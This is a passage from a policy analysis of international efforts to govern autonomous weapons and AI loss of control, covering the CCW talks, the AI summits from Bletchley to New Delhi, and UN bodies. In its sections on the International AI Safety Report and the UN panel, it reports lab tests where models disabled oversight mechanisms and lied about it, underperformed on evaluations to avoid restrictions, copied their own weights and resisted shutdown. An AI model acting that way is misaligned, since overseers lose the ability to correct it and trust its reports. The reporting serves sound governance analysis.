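### What the opponents wanted to keep

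The consensus rule let a few states block a treaty, and the United States and Russia wanted to because both expect an advantage from these weapons. A pilot can't control a drone remotely once the enemy jams its radio link, so heavy jamming in Ukraine has made drones that can finish an attack on their own valuable. Software can also react faster than people and direct more drones than a unit has pilots for.

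The opponents also have legal and humanitarian arguments. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that autonomous functions could spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, which nobody could say of buried mines. Campaigners against landmines could also cite the Red Cross study of past wars, but there was no comparable record for autonomous weapons. The burden of proof never shifted to militaries as it had with landmines in the 1990s.

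There was also little documented harm. In 2013 the campaign had no victims to present. The best-known early case is from Libya in 2020, where a UN panel reported that forces had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. The panel did not make clear whether the drones had chosen their own targets. Deen attributes the recent demand for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine and other wars. But human pilots steer many of those drones, and activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. Surgeons can recognise a mine injury, but they can't tell from a wound whether a person or a program chose the target. The harm may therefore remain hard to document even as these weapons spread.

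Disagreement over definitions slowed the talks for years. Britain long reserved the term "autonomous" for machines that understand a commander's broader intent, so a ban based on its definition would have covered no existing weapon. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A ban based on that definition would have forced militaries to give up equipment they rely on, including some missile defences that navies have used for decades.

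In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The mandate still failed two months later, so the lack of a definition was probably not the main obstacle. Løvold describes the experts' September report as heavily watered down, so the agreed wording may also have been loose enough to postpone the dispute.

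### The ban on blinding lasers

The same convention's consensus rule does not prevent every ban. In Vienna in October 1995, its members agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, which no army had used in war to blind people permanently. They adopted that protocol at the same review conference where they were failing to agree on landmines.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The Red Cross then brought together experts on lasers, eye injuries and law, who could describe the injury before anyone had suffered it in battle. By 1995 the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. The United States had resisted a ban, but on 1 September its defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. The members adopted the protocol six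 weeks later. It forbids states to use such lasers or transfer them to anyone, but does not forbid making them.

The protocol succeeded partly because it covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even if these occasionally blinded someone by accident. Autonomy is harder to isolate because engineers can add it to almost any drone, missile or gun. The software that lets a drone follow a moving vehicle may differ little from the software that lets it choose one to attack, so inspectors could not easily tell a permitted weapon from a forbidden one.

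Blinding lasers would have offered armies little that rifles did not, and American soldiers would have been among the victims. Autonomous weapons offer much more. In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic nevertheless treat the protocol banning blinding lasers as a model. They acknowledge that the two weapons differ, but argue that the wider dangers of autonomous weapons make a ban more urgent. Those dangers are a good reason to want a ban, but they come from the same versatility that makes the weapons attractive to armies.

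Other early bans also suggest that states are willing to ban a weapon before it does harm when they expect to lose little by it. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because an American delegate argued that later inventions might make air attack decisive. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft had improved, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Both could already reach any target with missiles launched from the ground, and the ban has lasted.

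### The wrong template?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer made the best-known criticism of the campaign's strategy in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They compared the campaign with successful ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that activists had copied the earlier strategies without adapting them enough to autonomous weapons. They recommended changing how the campaign presented the issue, whom it worked with and where it sought a treaty.

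One of Rosert and Sauer's main objections is to the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The equivalent claim was sound for landmines, since a buried mine explodes under anyone, but better sensors and software could make it false for autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer prefer to argue from human dignity that it is wrong to let an algorithm decide to kill a person, even if it identifies the person correctly. They also think that a ban on a category of weapon suits autonomy badly, and that a duty to keep human control over the use of force would suit it better.

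Campaigners can reply that they had already moved in this direction. In late 2019 the campaign published elements for a treaty that would create a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, prohibit some weapons and regulate others. It has also long used the argument from dignity. That argument has a political disadvantage, because a minister can see a field hospital full of amputees but has to be persuaded that a death is worse because software chose the victim.

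Campaigners have defended the landmine precedent more firmly on the question of where to negotiate. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), from Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, argued that willing states should negotiate on their own or in the General Assembly, and that the resulting treaty would stigmatise the weapons even for countries that stayed out. After the November conference, Løvold also concluded that states serious about rules would have to find another forum. A treaty without the great powers could do some good, as the landmine ban did, because cheap drones are spreading to many armies. But governments that expect to fight Russia may be reluctant to renounce a weapon that Russia keeps, as its neighbours were when they left the landmine ban.

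### Two meanings of human control

The norm of human control over the use of force concerns who decides to kill, and it is different from the norm of human control over AI systems. An AI agent that copied itself across company servers and resisted shutdown would breach the second norm without using a weapon. A drone that kept attacking after its operator had recalled it would breach both.

Many diplomatic statements are clear about which norm they mean. In 2023 Egypt's representative objected to leaving life-and-death decisions entirely to an algorithm (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). In a statement of 18 November, the Red Cross asked states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). But six days later its president told the Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method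 of war" should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). This wording could also cover software that plans operations without firing anything, though only in war.

China merged the two ideas more completely in a 2018 position paper, which proposed to define lethal autonomous weapons partly by traits that describe loss of control. The weapons would have to be impossible to stop once started, and able to learn and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations. This definition would exclude a weapon that chose its own victims but could be switched off, although most campaigners want to restrict such weapons.

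The meanings of "control" also overlap in the case of nuclear weapons. In 2025 the First Committee voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Here "control" means control over a system, which is close to how the UN's scientific panel on AI uses the word. Yet Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains the resolution as a call for humans to keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese presidents had also endorsed in 2024. An army could meet that demand by having an officer approve every launch, even if nobody understood the software that raised the alarm.

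Some of the same people campaign on both autonomous weapons and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that speakers there called for such negotiations. These alliances could help a norm on loss of control by attaching it to "human control", a phrase that most governments already accept. They could also harm it, since states that reject binding rules on weapons may suspect that any UN text on human control is a way of bringing those rules back.

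## Loss of control at the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

At the first of four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in a joint text that people might lose control of AI systems in general, not only of weapons. The wording on control became more precise at the second summit, in Seoul, and disappeared at the next two, in Paris and New Delhi. Over the same period, the number of signatories roughly tripled.

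### How the issue reached Bletchley

Within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, prominent scientists were warning about the systems that might follow it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

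The executives who signed were unusual in endorsing a warning about their own products. DuPont, by contrast, had at first dismissed the case against CFCs as speculation. Signing committed the executives to little, because the sentence did not say who should do what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites both texts to support a more demanding claim, that advanced AI receives less oversight than other high-risk industries.

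Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced in June 2023 that he would host a summit on AI safety. The summit gave the scientists a platform they could not have built themselves. Sunak also invited China, over objections from members of his own party, arguing that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. The UK Government (2023) presented the resulting declaration as the first time the United States, China and the EU had agreed on the risks of frontier AI. Only a few states are critical to a norm about frontier AI, so China's signature mattered more than the number of signatories. But China's cooperation had limits, and on the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

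### From "issues of control" to silence

| Summit | Wording on loss of control | Signatories | Who declined or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | No government represented there |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU | China |
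| Paris, February 2025 | None | 58 countries at first count | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 91 countries and organisations | No leading AI power |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) listed "issues of control" alongside intentional misuse as a source of substantial risk. The signatories thought that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to disclose how they would prevent "misuse and issues of control". The governments promised mainly to study the risks and to develop their own policies. The declaration was therefore mostly a statement of concern, but it contained the beginnings of a norm for companies.

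Ministers went further in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They listed evasion of human oversight as a severe risk, alongside help with chemical or biological weapons, and named behaviours that testers can look for, including deception, getting around safeguards, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent misuse and misalignment, and said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

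An agreed threshold would have defined what counts as a violation, and most norms need such a definition before they can spread widely. At Seoul, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, took a step toward one by promising to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. The Chinese government took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, and gave no public reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, although the EU signed again.

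The French summit produced no joint thresholds. Its statement is separate from the Paris declaration of November 2026. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists "safe" among desirable qualities, after "human-centric" and "ethical". The signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not repeat what those summits had said about control. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), they called for wider access to AI, warned against market concentration and set up an observatory for AI's energy use.

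The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". It contains "voluntary" ten times, once in a passage recognising the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". At Bletchley in 2023, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In 2026 they used a closely similar line, noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

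The New Delhi text had 88 endorsements when the summit closed and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed it. The text left out loss of control, but governments can agree on one that includes it, as Washington and Beijing did when they both signed the Bletchley text. What the hosts and the American government wanted from a summit had changed by 2026.

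### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley's most durable product is a scientific assessment. After the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The nominating countries named in the report include China but not the United States, which was represented in the first edition.

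The report defines loss of control more narrowly than the UN's scientific panel does. It uses the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that took engineers a day to stop could meet the panel's definition but not the report's.

Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. In other tests, models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations when told that high scores would restrict their deployment. One model copied files to new servers after researchers presented them as its own code and weights. Models still could not reliably pass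 the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Researchers had set up these situations, and the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

These failures are less reassuring than they look, because models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an evaluation and still be dangerous. The report also draws only on evidence published before December 2025. It found that the length of tasks that agents can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

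Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Some thought human extinction was plausible, while others expected that AI would never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Unlike the 1986 ozone assessment, the AI report could not give negotiators a clear forecast of damage, and by design it recommends no policies. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that, at a session in New Delhi, Bengio suggested scientists could also set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending any.

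The new edition focuses on risks at the frontier and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This made loss of control more prominent in the report while it was disappearing from the summits' declarations. The two ministers who wrote forewords did not mention it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote of "security, opportunity and growth", and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

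### Investment, access and a new American government

No secretariat or treaty fixes the agenda of these summits, so each host can choose its own. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. In a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. France then held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

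France used its summit to attract capital, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the Indian meeting as strong on investment, with a $200 billion boost, and weaker on binding commitments. Many participants had hoped it would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. A host trying to attract those companies has little reason to open with the risk of losing control of their products.

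The United States had also changed its position. President Biden's government had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris summit. At the summit, his vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned them against excessive regulation.

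The refusals to sign in Paris are nevertheless weak evidence of governments' views on loss of control, since the statement did not address it. Britain's stated reasons suggest that it wanted the statement to do more. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. American influence is clearer in New Delhi, where the United States accepted a text built around voluntary measures. Nobody has published the drafts, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording was a concession to the United States and how much India wanted anyway.

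### Distant risks and present harms

Many critics welcomed the change of subject. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm AI was already doing. Before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, told Sunak that the people most affected by AI had been left out of his summit. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked in London the week of the summit whether a faulty algorithm that took away an old man's health insurance was not "existential for him".

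Their case starts from the fact that few people in ministries understand AI. When these officials work on a system nobody has built, they have less time for fraud, faked sexual images and biased welfare decisions, which already have victims. The companies also benefit, because an executive who warns of extinction advertises the power of his product and draws attention away from how his firm treats workers and data today. Strict rules for frontier models could then protect the leading firms, since those that already have such models can meet the rules most easily.

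Poorer countries have a further grievance. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Being left behind is the more likely danger for a government that can afford neither the systems nor the computing power to run them. China and India made a similar argument about CFCs, and joined the ozone treaty after richer members created a fund to pay for substitutes. Governments in New Delhi welcomed a voluntary charter on access to AI, but their declaration promises no comparable fund.

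The claim that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms has less support. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, 2025). Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This finding about the public may not apply to ministries with fixed budgets, but the summit texts also suggest that the two concerns can coexist. Bletchley's signatories mentioned fairness, privacy and bias as well as loss of control, and the New Delhi declaration omitted all four. The Paris statement did address work, energy and market power, so dropping loss of control may have helped some present concerns for a year.

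Many remedies, including independent testing, incident reporting and human oversight, can reveal a biased model as well as a deceptive one. In New Delhi, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, answered the argument from development by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, but it could not run an air hub without caring how others build and maintain them. By the same reasoning, a country that imports its AI has a strong interest in safety because it cannot inspect the laboratories that build it.

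The critics are more convincing about who sets the agenda and who pays than about timing. Bengio and colleagues warn that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation, so waiting until people are harmed might mean starting too late.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In autumn 2025, scientists and campaigners tried to turn concern about loss of control into a specific rule. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement.

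The organisers suggested examples of what to ban, but the signatories did not commit themselves to a particular list. Some examples concern loss of control, including AI that copies itself without permission and systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. Others, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, concern uses that a state might order. The open list made the call easier to sign but left governments with the hardest part, which was agreeing on what to ban. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement that the call asked for.

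The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the American populist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. They had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, accepting that the danger deserved priority, but the prohibition would have stopped work their companies were doing.

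A ban also needs a way to determine which models it covers. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most would start to regulate a model once its training used a certain amount of computation. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest would cover models smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Any threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

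Testing for dangerous abilities is more direct but raises the question of who has to prove what, which also arose over landmines. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers need convincing evidence that a model is dangerous before they intervene. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Scholefield and colleagues point out that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe, so requiring such evidence could stop development altogether if regulators applied the rule strictly. Supporters of a ban might welcome that, but it would make the rule much harder for the United States and China to accept.

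### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations and expects the main event to cost about six million Swiss francs.

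The second priority uses the word "safe" again, but applies it to the use of AI, and an agent could also escape control inside a laboratory before anyone outside has used it. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries that promote freedom online, listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. Switzerland also wants developing countries to take part fully, as the New Delhi summit emphasized.

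The 2027 Geneva summit may face more pressure for results. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found that the people it consulted were clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026), so anything started in Geneva will depend on a new host a year later.

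## The General Assembly, its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The hosts of the AI summits chose their own guests and agendas, whereas the UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states, most of which have no frontier developers and were not at Bletchley. The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024. In August 2025 it created two lasting institutions, the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments adopted these texts without a vote. None of the texts mentions loss of control, but the panel has since raised it explicitly.

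### What the Assembly's texts leave out

| Text | Date | Main subject | Closest wording to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States | March 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | Human oversight of automated decisions |
| Resolution 78/311, proposed by China | July 2024 | Helping developing countries build AI capacity | None |
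| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Digital cooperation, including AI | "human oversight of technology" |
| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | Creating the panel and the Dialogue | "robust human oversight", as a topic for discussion |

The American resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the Morning Star, and UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) presented it as a breakthrough. The resolution explains "safe, secure and trustworthy" with a list of qualities, such as reliable, explainable and ethical, that does not include the ability to stop a system. It encourages human oversight, but in a passage about people affected by automated decisions. A bank could follow that advice by letting customers appeal automated loan refusals, but the advice does not address an agent that hides its actions from its operators. The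 resolution comes closer to a candidate norm where it encourages users and outsiders to report AI incidents, though it names no authority to receive the reports.

Four months earlier, the American government had signed the Bletchley text, which refers to "issues of control". It may have left the subject out of its own UN draft because it wanted every government to agree, and many cared more about getting access to AI. China addressed access directly. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, justified resolution 78/311 by pointing to the widening gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries.

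In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future, governments recognised a need "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology". The phrase is broad enough to include loss of control, but it covers all technology and assigns no duties. The more important part of the Compact was the governments' promise to set up the panel and the Dialogue.

Governments kept the promise eleven months later with resolution 79/325, whose full text is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). According to the UN's website for the event, the resolution assigns the Dialogue several subjects, including "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The word "robust" brings the phrase closer to what the panel means by control, but governments agreed only to discuss it. The UN's report of the adoption,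 *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, described the purpose of both bodies as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides.

All three resolutions cover only civilian AI. The panel therefore could not assess an agent that escaped from a defence ministry's network, even though it would pose the same technical problem as one that escaped from a company.

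### How governments appoint the panel and limit it

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general invites applications and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The current members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and Iran, Israel and Russia have one each. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had presented the red lines call, as co-chairs.

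Governments considered giving themselves more control over the panel. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes an earlier version with a "Plenary on AI", a new Assembly body that would have met twice a year, discussed the panel's work and elected ten members of an appointment committee from states' nominees. The final resolution dropped this body and instead has the panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The change protected the scientists from some political pressure, but it removed a standing forum in which governments would regularly have had to respond to them.

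The Assembly created the panel by consensus, but appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Most governments therefore recognise the panel as an expert authority, but the United States, whose companies lead the field, does not.

The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to the UN transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the prescribing would happen the following week in Geneva, where the panel was to hand its findings to governments at the Dialogue.

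The scientists may not propose rules, and the Geneva meeting, the first to receive their findings, had no power to make any. Under resolution 79/325, the meeting's co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate or adopt. After the second Dialogue, in 2027, the co-chairs will consult governments for the first time on "common understandings" about priorities, for use in a review of the Global Digital Compact.

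### What the panel found about control

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks, using evidence up to May 2026. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

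The panel is most concerned about how people would discover such behaviour. It found, as the *International AI Safety Report* did, that models increasingly recognise tests and can mislead evaluators. Developers design most tests of their own models and choose which results to share with governments. Existing oversight does not reliably catch a model that pretends to accept its training or pursues a hidden goal. The panel added that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which would leave less time to solve the problem.

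Governments in the Assembly have repeatedly endorsed human oversight, but the panel also found that nobody has turned it into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when people must intervene, whether they can reverse an action and who is accountable. Placing a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the results. The panel suggests that people should concentrate on tasks that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or require ethical judgement. Until governments settle these details, endorsing human oversight commits them to very little, and it would be hard to show that a government had failed to provide it.

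The evidence has limits. Researchers designed the shutdown tests, and the panel gave no probability for a serious loss of control outside the laboratory. But the need for broad agreement probably made the report more cautious than many of its authors would have been alone. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio went a little further in the press release from the United Nations (2026), warning that there is no scientific assurance against a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether people misuse it or it acts by itself.

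Loss of control was also only one of many subjects in the report, which ranged from crop forecasting to sexual deepfakes of children. The panel assessed seven domains and placed loss of control mainly under security, alongside bias and flattery by chatbots. Governments could therefore welcome the report for different reasons. The panel gave loss of control more prominence in its September brief on agents. It plans to publish its first full report in 2027.

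### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By comparison, 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit. The Dialogue was the first large meeting on AI governance open to every UN member, so it gives a better picture of what governments in general want than any of the summits.

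Several leaders, including the president of Ireland, raised loss of control, according to an attendee's notes published as the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. They warned that top companies were moving towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that human control was shrinking. They argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. One of the thematic discussions, on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", lasted nearly three hours.

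The subject did not make it into the conclusions. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI promises a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
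- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

None of the four points is about people's ability to direct or stop AI systems, and two are largely about capacity and the gap between rich and poor countries. So a week after the panel's warning, the co-chairs did not see control of AI agents as a main point of agreement. Other governments did not necessarily reject the warning that several leaders gave, because the co-chairs were looking for agreement and a warning from several leaders would not have qualified.

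Campaigners did not press the issue of loss of control much either. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request that the summary include red lines against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. These all concern what people do with AI. Unlike the examples attached to the 2025 call for red lines, the list does not mention systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

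The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the meeting for seldom identifying who was responsible for the problems it discussed, including the frontier companies that build increasingly powerful systems. This is a serious fault under Finnemore and Sikkink's definition of a norm, which requires that a norm apply to actors "with a given identity". A general call for safer AI does not give any particular actor a reason to feel bound by it.

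The more promising proposals were technical. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with countries using common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House thinks such steps are possible even while the great powers compete, but the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. These steps resemble the slow route to a norm through regular technical work, and incident reporting is the candidate norm best suited to that route. Compatible reports would help only if the companies with the most capable agents filed them.

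### Development and the third meaning of control

Most governments know AI mainly as something they buy from abroad. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Ministers from these countries have good reason to ask first for computing power, trained staff and a say in the rules.

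This concern gives "control" a third meaning in UN debates, besides control over weapons and control over AI systems. Countries that rely on foreign models and data centres may lose what the panel calls "practical control" over standards and safeguards. A government can regain this control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The foreign developer then cannot cut off access, but it also cannot watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty version, and users can remove the safeguards. Giving a country more control over its technology may therefore make dangerous systems harder to contain.

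The two aims can also support each other. Most governments, including many in rich countries, cannot assess a frontier model themselves, so they must rely on the developer's assurance that it is controllable. The panel mentions national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build expertise. Funding these institutes would serve both development and control, whereas data centres alone would do little for control.

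A bargain like the one over ozone is harder to imagine. The ozone fund paid developing countries to give up chemicals they were making or might soon have made. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI, but most of its likely recipients have no frontier laboratories to restrain. In return, they could offer mainly political support, and perhaps some pressure as customers. At an expert discussion of extreme risks around the Dialogue, participants pointed to the leverage that buyers and suppliers of energy and components have over AI companies, and cited the landmine ban as an example of what small and medium states can do (FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The landmine comparison has the weakness discussed earlier, that the ban could save lives without the great powers.

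### What 128 speeches measure

World leaders gave AI far more attention at the General Assembly in September 2026 than ever before. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said at the close of the annual general debate that 128 delegations had addressed AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. More of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

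The increase is real, but it is partly due to a low starting point. The debate four years earlier took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost any concern about AI would have grown since then.

A president who asks for cheaper computing power also counts the same as one who warns that nobody may be able to shut down an AI agent. At most 128 delegations can have raised loss of control, since every speech about it is also a speech about AI, but the figure sets no minimum. Rahman did not give a separate number for loss of control, and his summary stressed better public services, scientific discovery, the needs of developing countries and the danger of "a new divide".

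To measure where loss of control stands on the agenda, researchers would have to read the speeches, apply the panel's definition, and exclude passages that use the word "control" about weapons or dependence on foreign suppliers. They would then record whether each speaker only described a danger or also asked for a rule. Comparing the 128 with Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states would be a mistake, because mentioning a subject is far less than adopting a norm.

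### The vote on Russia's draft

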